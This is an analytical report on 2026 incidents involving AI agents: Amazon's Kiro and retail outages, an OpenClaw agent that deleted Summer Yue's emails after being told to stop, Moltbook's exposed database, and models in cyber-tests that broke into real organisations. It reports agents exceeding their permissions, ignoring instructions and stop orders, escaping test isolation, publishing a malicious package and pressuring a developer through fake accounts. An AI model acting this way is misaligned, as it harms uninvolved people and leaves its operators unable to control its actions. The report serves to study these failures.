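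Some retellings made the outage sound much larger than anyone had reported. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) says Kiro took down "AWS for 13 hours", but the interruption affected one billing tool in part of one country. The Financial Times itself noted that a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which took ChatGPT and many other services offline, was far more severe.

The two sides also disagree about a second outage. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had been central to an earlier disruption at AWS, and three of them named Amazon Q Developer, a chatbot that helps engineers write code. Amazon first attributed "both instances" to user error and said that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its blog post, it then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened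 elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon disputes which division had the outage, but does not deny that it happened. The division matters to AWS's customers, but has much less bearing on whether AI tools have contributed to more than one outage at the company.

### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a single week, according to Roytburg (2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The best known began on the afternoon of March 5. For about six hours, many customers could not check out, see prices or open their account details. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). An Amazon spokesperson attributed the outage to a "software code deployment" (Retail Customer Experience, 2026, *Amazon website, app glitch impacts online customers*).

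Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who oversees Amazon's e-commerce infrastructure, then asked engineers to attend the March 10 session of a weekly operations meeting that is normally optional. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, whose characteristics included a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". It also listed as a contributing factor new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. It did not specify which incidents the group would discuss.

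Before the meeting, somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes. Tech Brew and Nolan credit CNBC with discovering this, while Roytburg credits the Financial Times and says the newspaper saw both versions. Nobody has publicly explained the deletion. Amazon may have wanted to remove an embarrassing admission, or Treadwell's staff may have decided that a draft overstated AI's role.

In a second rebuttal, Amazon said the meeting had reviewed several unrelated incidents from a single week, only one of which involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. Amazon also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims, but did not specify which.

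Amazon's reply and the briefing note could both be true. One of the week's incidents could have involved AI tools, as Amazon said, while AI-assisted changes contributed to the longer run of failures described in the note. According to NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, Treadwell dated the start of that trend to the third quarter of 2025. "AI-written code" is also a narrower category than "Gen-AI assisted changes". An engineer who alters a setting on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if the AI wrote no code.

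The widely repeated figures for lost orders appear to come from the same Business Insider report on internal documents, and Amazon gave no figures in its public reply. According to NDTV, which repeated the figures, Q was among the causes of a March 2 incident that showed customers wrong delivery times at checkout and led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. It also reported that the March 5 outage led to 6.3 million lost orders, after someone deployed a change to production without the formal documentation and approval process.

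If those figures are right, the incident linked to an AI tool accounted for only about 2% of the orders lost in the two outages. It is probably also the incident involving the outdated wiki, although Amazon did not date the wiki incident. The headline of Roytburg's article says that the website crashed because of the wiki advice, which readers could easily take to mean the six-hour outage. On the available evidence, the six-hour outage came from a change that skipped the usual checks, which is more like Knight's unchecked server than an agent deleting a database.

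### Whether senior approval became compulsory

The Financial Times reported that, according to Treadwell's briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It also told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

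Amazon did tighten its rules, judging by the internal documents. Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect shoppers. According to NDTV, engineers working on these systems would have to get two people to review each change, document it in an internal approval tool, and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called these temporary measures "controlled friction" and promised more durable safeguards later. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* also reports the reset, along with Amazon's denial of the sign-off rule.

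The denial and the reset are compatible if the stricter reviews applied to every important change, so that engineers working on Tier-1 systems needed more approval than before whether or not they used AI. Amazon may also have drafted the AI-specific rule and dropped it before it took effect, in which case the newspaper's description of the note would also be accurate. Most likely, Amazon made review stricter for its critical retail systems but did not adopt a general rule requiring senior approval for AI-assisted work.

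### Testing "user error, not AI"

User error and AI can both be necessary causes of an outage, although Amazon's defence presented them as alternatives. One way to check whether both were necessary in December is to change one element of that outage and ask what would probably have happened.

Amazon is right that the deletion could have happened without an agent, since an engineer with the same excessive permissions could have done it by hand. But an engineer probably wouldn't have. Engineers who know that customers are using a service will usually try a repair that keeps it running before removing everything it runs on. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, made a similar point to Tech Brew, saying that human operators understand the wider environment and what they should not do, whereas an AI will use whatever it can reach to achieve its goal. This generalisation has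 plenty of exceptions. Grigorev, who approved the command that deleted his database, is not a clear exception, because an agent had proposed the command.

If Kiro had worked with a role that did not allow it to delete the environment, AWS would have refused the command. Kiro might have failed to solve the original problem, or caused a smaller one, but Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up. Amazon is therefore right to emphasize access controls as a means of prevention, and narrower permissions would have protected PocketOS too.

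Removing either the agent or the excessive permissions would probably have prevented the outage, so both were causes. This assumes the Financial Times' sources are right that Kiro chose the deletion. If the engineer had told Kiro to delete and recreate the environment, the agent would have done little more than carry out the engineer's decision quickly, and Amazon's description would be nearly correct. The newspaper reported that Amazon wrote an internal postmortem, which ought to show who made the choice, but Amazon's public statement does not describe the commands or say who proposed them.

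Calling the cause "user error" also blames one engineer for a decision that seems to have been partly the company's. If employees are right that Amazon's AI tools received the same permissions as their operators, then anyone whose role was too broad also gave the agent too much access. Engineers often have permissions they rarely use, and rely on their own judgement to avoid the dangerous ones. An agent with the same role may lack that judgement, so a role that was safe enough for years can become risky when an agent starts using it.

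Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action", which gives a person the chance to stop a command before it runs. Broad permissions do not fully explain why this other safeguard failed. Someone may have approved the deletion without understanding it or turned the requests off, or Kiro may not have requested authorisation. A person who approves a bad command needs clearer information about its effects, but if someone turned the requests off, the company needs to decide who may do that in production.

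Amazon also told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told Tech Brew that the standard for AI code is the human error rate. But outages can increase even if the error rate stays the same. If engineers with AI tools make twice as many changes and each change is as likely to fail as before, there will be twice as many failures. Amazon did not publish the counts needed to compare error rates.

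Amazon's argument is stronger for the wiki incident. Without the AI tool, the engineer might have searched the wiki, found the same outdated page and made the same mistake. However, a person reading the page might have noticed an old date or a reference to a system that no longer exists, which an AI tool's summary can leave out. Amazon said the tool "inferred" the advice, so the advice may not have been on the page. Whether the engineer relied too much on the tool depends on how easy the advice was to check, which Amazon has not said.

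Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" goes too far, since the bad advice came from an AI tool. More usefully, Amazon admitted that its systems had let an engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. Engineers will sometimes follow bad advice from colleagues, manuals or AI tools, so a retailer needs to limit the damage one such mistake can do. The December outage lasted 13 hours but was better contained, affecting only one service and not spreading to AWS's computing, storage or databases.

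Quinn argues that Amazon's reaction was more worrying than the outages, which he does not think were unusually frequent or severe. He could not recall AWS ever publishing a post to correct a newspaper about an ordinary outage, yet Amazon published two in three weeks when the reports mentioned AI. He thinks a company with a healthy engineering culture would accept that the tool contributed and explain what it was changing. Amazon did explain some of its changes, so the criticism is a little unfair. But employees who expect their company to blame the user may be slower to report that an AI tool misled them, and the company would then learn less about how its tools fail.

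### Pressure to use AI, and job cuts

Some employees and critics suspect that the way Amazon managed its engineers contributed to the outages. Employees told the Financial Times that the company had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely. Bansal (2026) interviewed more than half a dozen current and former corporate employees for the Guardian article *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, and they described a less uniform practice. Managers had dashboards showing how much their teams used AI, and some aimed for at least 80% of the team to use it each week, but one engineer said that "every team treats it differently".

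Amazon told Bansal that it does not require teams to use AI tools or instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations. It did not deny tracking usage, and said it wanted to know which tools worked well. Employees reported that promotion documents now asked how a candidate had used AI. The 80% figure may have been a company target, a goal that some managers adopted, or both. None of these is strictly a mandate, but they may feel much like one to an engineer whose manager checks the dashboard every day.

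Later events suggest that the pressure to use AI was real. In May 2026 Amazon shut down KiroRank, an internal leaderboard that ranked employees by how much they used Kiro. Some staff had been giving the tool pointless work to climb the ranking, a practice called "tokenmaxxing" after the tokens, or small pieces of text, by which AI companies measure usage. An employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they were not using AI enough. Amazon described the leaderboard as an informal project by a group of employees, and Treadwell told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had also told employees that token use would not count in their performance reviews, but that several worried managers watched it anyway. By November, Amazon had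 revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over the amount of AI they use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026).

It is much less clear that this pressure caused any of the outages, though it plausibly could have. Engineers who need to show that they use AI may give it jobs it does badly, or produce more code than their colleagues have time to read. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Another told Bansal about a feature on which an AI agent had supposedly saved a week of work, but reviewers had left dozens of comments on basic problems in the code. The review worked in that case, but it used up much of the time saved. A user experience researcher said some trainers recommended checking each step carefully, but instructors in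 several sessions said employees could simply ask the AI to check its own work.

These accounts come from a few people who chose to speak to journalists, and they describe daily work, not the outages. No source has reported that a target led the engineer in December to use Kiro or the engineer in March to consult an AI tool. Amazon says the largest outage, on March 5, involved no AI-written code. The timing fits to some extent, since Kiro launched in July 2025 and Treadwell dated the run of incidents to the quarter that began that month, but many other things will have changed that quarter at a company as large as Amazon. Comparing failure rates between teams that use AI heavily and similar teams that don't would provide much stronger evidence, and Amazon presumably has the records to do so.

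The evidence for blaming layoffs is also mostly testimony. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, and it announced about 16,000 more cuts in January 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Several engineers told the Financial Times that the job cuts had left their units with more "Sev2" incidents each day, which are problems that need a rapid response to prevent an outage. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages. The engineers' accounts are better evidence that incidents rose than that the job cuts were the cause.

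The October and January cuts also came too late to have started a trend that began in the third quarter of 2025, although they could have made it worse. Amazon had cut more than 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, which might have contributed too. But the totals don't show how many engineers Amazon lost from the affected systems, because they cover many kinds of corporate work, and Roytburg writes that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers. Quinn makes the narrower, more defensible point that Amazon responded to the December outage by requiring peer review, which takes up experienced staff's time, while it was cutting thousands of jobs and encouraging the remaining staff to produce code faster.

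## OpenClaw and Moltbook: personal agents with full access to their owners' accounts

After its outages, Amazon could order peer review and narrow its engineers' permissions, but people who run an agent at home have to set such limits themselves. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), OpenClaw was the most widely deployed personal agent in early 2026, and it is free, open-source software with full access to its owner's computer and connections to services such as Gmail. The owner texts it on WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can sort mail, manage a calendar, browse the web and run commands.

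*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw works. A program called the gateway runs on the owner's computer. When a message arrives, the gateway combines it with the chat history and a list of permitted tools, then sends all of this to a language model, which for most users runs on an AI company's servers. The model returns an action, such as searching the inbox, and the gateway carries it out.

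The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the software in November 2025 as a weekend project. It was called WhatsApp Relay, then Clawdbot, then Moltbot, before becoming OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. By then, according to Steinberger's announcement in *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026), it had drawn 2 million visitors in a week and had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like. Willison (2026) reported 196,000 stars less than three months after work on the code began. In mid-February, Steinberger joined OpenAI and the project moved to an open-source foundation, according to O'Reilly.

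"Most non-techies should not install this," Steinberger warned, according to Enterprise Security Tech. In December 2025, OpenClaw's *Security* (2025) described giving an agent command-line access to a computer as "spicy", and said the agent could run any command and, with WhatsApp access, message anyone. By May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation stated that no setup was "perfectly secure" and advised owners to start with the least access that worked and widen it as they gained confidence.

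The default settings did not follow that advice. According to the same documentation, OpenClaw ran commands on the owner's computer without asking for approval, a deliberate convenience that the developers called "intentional UX". It also ran them outside a sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits what commands can reach, unless the owner switched one on. Owners could tighten these settings, but those who kept the defaults gave the agent broad access from the first day.

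### Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she had tried OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks and it had behaved well. She then connected it to her real inbox, asked what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

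The agent started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. A comment in one of the agent's commands described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that was not on its keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. It carried on, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it.

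Reports of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says "hundreds", while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent tried to delete them. The posts Willison reproduces give no number. The agent seems to have moved the messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue may well have been able to recover them.

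Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a conversation to fit the model's memory, and that her instruction was lost in the process. This is plausible, but it rests on her own account and doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new instructions. Perhaps the software did not pass them to the model until a batch of commands had finished. An instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. Yue wrote that she had previously deleted every such instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

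### How an agent loses an instruction

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. This has to hold everything the agent is working with, including the owner's messages, the agent's replies and the text of every email it opens. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that when the window is nearly full, a model summarizes the older part of the conversation and the summary replaces those messages. The most recent messages stay unchanged. The full conversation remains on the computer's disk, but from then on the model works from the summary.

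An instruction the owner gave once, early in the chat, is therefore lost unless the summary includes it. A summary can describe the task well and still leave out the condition attached to it. Nothing in the summary shows the model that a condition is missing, so deleting the emails looks like the obvious next step.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this after reading about Yue's case. They asked an agent running on a small open model to suggest emails for deletion, and told it not to act until they said so. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), they had it compacted and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. In one of these, the summary had changed the request for suggestions into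 a task to delete promotional and spam mail.

Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent made unauthorised deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it and in 2 of the 25 that kept it. The missing instruction was a large part of the cause, although "Continue" is ambiguous and an agent could take it as permission. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In those 13, the model disobeyed a rule it had just received.

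Leading commercial models also lose instructions when their context is compacted into a summary, and some lose far more than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, because each summary builds on the one before and nothing restores a lost rule. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about half a rule per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex nearly all three, although the models had explicit instructions to include constraints that should persist.

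Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them, losing 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that an agent can recover the goal by rereading its own files, while a prohibition often appears only in the chat. A lost prohibition is also hard to notice, because the agent keeps working and the result may be good.

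Wang and colleagues found a far lower survival rate, 17% on average, in a broader set of tests. They used mostly small open models and inserted one constraint at the start of a very long conversation, so the 81% is probably closer to what users of good coding tools experience. They also had a small model list the user's constraints separately, and the software attached this list to the summary. More than 90% of the constraints then survived.

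Yue had done more testing than many users do, but her test inbox was evidently too small to trigger compaction. She therefore could not learn much from weeks of good results about how the agent would handle the large inbox, though few people at the time would have known that size mattered in this way. Giving the agent more than read access was the more avoidable mistake. She wanted only suggestions, and with read-only access the agent could not have deleted mail even after compaction dropped her instruction. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that the agent apologised and promised to save her request as a permanent rule. Such a rule might survive compaction, but it would still be an instruction that the agent could fail to follow.

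### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular at the same time as OpenClaw. Its founder said that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it and that AI had built it from his design. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers got into the site's production database within minutes. The site had no working access rules, so anyone could read or change its records without logging in.

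The database contained 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on January 31, 2026. Moltbook made the first fix in less than an hour and a half, but the researchers kept finding more problems, including one that still let strangers edit posts. Moltbook made the last fix at 1:00 UTC the next morning, just under three hours after the report.

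About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, so the exposure affected far fewer people than agents. A token let its holder impersonate an agent on Moltbook but did not give access to the owner's computer. The exposure of private conversations was worse in one respect, because some contained keys to OpenAI accounts, so Moltbook's mistake also exposed accounts at an unrelated company. Strangers could also have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents would read, though Wiz did not report that anyone had.

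A professional programmer could have left out the same rules. The founder was careless in opening the site to the public without a check that would have taken an expert minutes. Someone who did not write the code, and perhaps could not read it, is also less likely to notice what is missing. Wiz writes that it repeatedly finds exposed keys and passwords in applications built this way.

### Installations open to the internet

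OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but many owners put it on the open internet. On January 31, 2026, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 such installations by searching for the title of the program's control page. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reported that the security company Bitsight had observed more than 30,000 between January 27 and February 8. In February another company, SecurityScorecard, found 40,214 at 28,663 internet addresses and judged 63% of them vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

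Later counts vary more. longform.social reports that SecurityScorecard counted 135,000 installations in February and Censys counted 63,070 on March 31, and attributes the difference to timing and method. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats reports of about 500,000 in late March, roughly eight times the Censys count. The Censys count is safer to use because Censys confirmed each installation from technical details in the installation's responses. It is nearly three times the January figure, but Censys had changed its method, so some of the increase may come from better detection.

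Outsiders can reach an exposed installation, but they may still need a password to get in. The exposed installations may also be a small share of the total, since *Agents Unleashed* reports millions of installations. Still, people were looking for them. A sensor run by the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 searches for OpenClaw and other AI tools between March 10 and April 13. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to errors in setting up containers (ready-made software packages), to the use of rented servers, and to owners' choices.

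### How a small risk becomes a shared one

If one owner in a hundred exposes an installation by mistake, a thousand owners will leave only ten exposed, and hardly anyone would bother to look for them. With a million owners, there would be ten thousand exposed installations running the same software with the same flaws, enough to make it worthwhile for an attacker who gets into one to write a program that tries the rest. Each owner's risk therefore depends partly on how many other people have installed the software, which owners can't learn by examining their own computers.

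Many people never change an agent's default settings, so a developer who lets commands run without approval by default makes that choice for all of them. The choice can also spread to other products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* notes that companies often copy open-source agents like OpenClaw or take ideas from them.

Not all of these shared risks are cascading failures. If compaction causes a thousand agents to each lose an instruction, none of the resulting accidents causes another. A flaw in the common software can harm many owners on the same day, but those harms share a cause rather than causing one another. Moltbook came closer to a cascade, because a fault in one service exposed keys to another. Agents that read one another's posts could have spread the harm further.

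### The case for the users

Many users had good reasons to accept the risk. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* found that early adopters liked having a single assistant across all their tools. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Clawdbot the AI agent taking the internet by storm* observes that the software holds credentials for every service it touches because it needs them. An agent can't sort a user's mail, for example, without permission to read it.

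Users also mostly risked their own data, whereas PocketOS's customers had never chosen to depend on an agent. An adult who has read the warnings may reasonably decide that saving an hour a day is worth some risk to an inbox. Many users took precautions. According to *Agents Unleashed*, Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) drew on Reddit posts and GitHub reports to collect 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer.

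This defence has limits. A separate computer protects the files on the main one, but not the accounts that the agent can log in to. Yue's agent was running on a Mac mini when it deleted her emails. Email also contains other people's secrets, and an agent that can send messages can embarrass or mislead people who never installed it. The defence is strongest for a hobbyist with a spare email account and much weaker for someone who connects a work account.

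### What had changed by late 2026

OpenClaw's developers fixed many flaws and restricted some risky behaviour. From March 2026, the software ran add-ons from copied projects only after the owner had marked them as trusted, according to it-huset's *Phase 3*. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and that the developers fixed all those that needed action.

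In late November, OpenClaw's *Security* described the defaults as "conservative". On an ordinary computer, the gateway accepts only local connections, which Censys had already found to be the default in January. Most chat services give unknown senders a pairing code instead of passing their messages to the agent, and group chats need the owner's permission. The container version still accepts outside connections by default, and OpenClaw tells owners to protect it with a login.

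The change most relevant to Yue is that OpenClaw now keeps a copy of the owner's current request in the compaction summary, even through repeated compactions. Yue's condition was part of her request, so the copy would probably have preserved it. OpenClaw can also check the summary for unfinished requests, and it warns the owner if the result is still poor. A rule from an earlier conversation could still disappear, and when the required facts do not fit, OpenClaw uses a fallback described as "deliberately lossy".

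The agent's access changed less. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that version 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and that its new store for passwords and keys was unencrypted. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) describes a user's test of a September version in which the agent changed and deleted files outside its assigned folder. OpenClaw's built-in security check had flagged the missing sandbox, so an owner who ran the check would have been warned.

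Tighter limits reduce what an agent can do. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) compared OpenClaw with SeClaw, a variant designed for security, and concluded that SeClaw was safer partly because it did less. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that version 2.0 added shared cloud sessions, which make OpenClaw more useful to groups. When several colleagues share an agent, a careless instruction from one of them can damage the others' work, so it is harder to argue that users are risking only their own data.

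## AI security tests that broke into real systems in 2026

Many of the people who gave OpenClaw too much access were hobbyists, but professional security testers made a similar mistake. In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. All three companies used the same outside tester, Irregular, which builds simulated networks for AI models to attack.

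AI companies run such tests before releasing a model to learn how much damage it could do by hacking. The tests are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a secret, the "flag". Testers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking so they can measure everything the model can do. The isolation of the test network is then the main protection for everyone else.

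In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases involving different Claude models. In each case the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

### The four Anthropic cases

The earliest case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally gave its target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which cut off the target and made the exercise impossible. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other routes to the flag and got into a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation. It gained administrator access there, changed settings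 and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the model ran out of tokens.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of an invented company's chat application. A real company had almost the same name. In four separate runs, the model failed to find the user's name in the simulated application, came across the real company's site and attacked it. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. Anthropic's first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), called this the most serious impact of the three cases Anthropic then knew about.

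The machine that an unreleased research model was targeting shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for a replacement, the model scanned roughly 9,000 other machines and broke into one real company's system, which it mistook for part of the exercise. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real. That may have been luck, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays that Anthropic ran from that point.

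Claude Mythos 5 read that staff at its fictional target regularly installed a certain Python package. No package with that name existed yet on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed, so the model published a malicious one there, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. The package could have spread much further, but PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour.

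### How the break-ins came to light

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed this while it was happening. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its past test runs, and by July 24 it had found three of the four cases. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30.

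The earliest of those three cases dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not detected the intrusions either. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found it in August while gathering material for METR, which independently evaluates AI models. It notified the victim, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

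### An assumption that nobody checked

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. These explanations differ somewhat, because a misconfigured test has a setting that nobody wanted, while a misunderstanding suggests that one side may have expected internet access and the other may not have. A source quoted in Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) said the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular gave the models access "unintentionally", although it argues that a full test of their hacking ability requires the internet.

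Under either explanation, the mistake was careless, because the companies could have discovered the problem by trying to load a public web page from a test machine before the first run. Crane had made a similar error about his token at PocketOS, but Railway's design had encouraged it. Anthropic and Irregular had less excuse, because their testers' job is to find unintended routes through a network. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

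The prompts also included the untested assumption. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane had told their agents what not to touch, but the prompts in these tests did not identify which systems were off limits. They also made a false statement about the internet, which gave the models a reason to treat real websites as part of the test.

### Why Anthropic also blamed its models

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models' conduct. It withdrew that view in September, and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and were reckless in pursuing the flag. It had based its earlier view on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about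 the models' beliefs from what they wrote. Readers of the PocketOS agent's confession similarly read too much into what a model wrote.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was probably in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each result from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the run.

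The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, and changed what it saw. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. If it had been acting on a sincere belief in the simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behaviour more. The model reliably abandoned its original upload route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

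Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged the company's participation. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. That fell to about 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator's message forbade it. When the researchers offered the research model a penalty-free way to abandon an impossible task, it always took that option within four turns of finding its target gone. In both cases, clearer instructions would probably have prevented the attack even with the internet connected.

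### Whether carelessness is a full explanation

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, so the operators' mistake was a necessary cause. As with Amazon's Kiro outage, though, it was probably not the only cause. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, it held back on the next turn only about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back every time. This suggests that the same careless setup could have been harmless with a different model, although a single turn is a limited test and Opus 5 did badly at a similar point in the research model's run.

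A separate case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. An overlooked internet connection can't explain this, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. One could still argue that AISI was careless to give a model without its usual safeguards open access to the internet, and it has since stopped doing so as standard practice.

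Anthropic's earlier decisions also affected the model's behaviour. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's poor conduct. The decision is hard to call careless, because safety tests at the time showed only a small difference between the versions, within the normal variation. But Anthropic both made the model and ran the test, so blaming the model still leaves Anthropic responsible.

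The day after Anthropic's first disclosure, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos described the cases mainly as a failure of containment. He argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. This is good advice for anyone running such a test, because an operator can check a network connection much more reliably than a model's judgement. But his argument now looks incomplete as an explanation of what Mythos 5 did once it was online.

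### Meta and Google

Meta said on August 5, 2026 that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in another company's service during a test, after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also relays a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the victim's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery noted that Meta had not confirmed the alteration or released a full report. Meta promised to publish one when it finished investigating, according to *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026).

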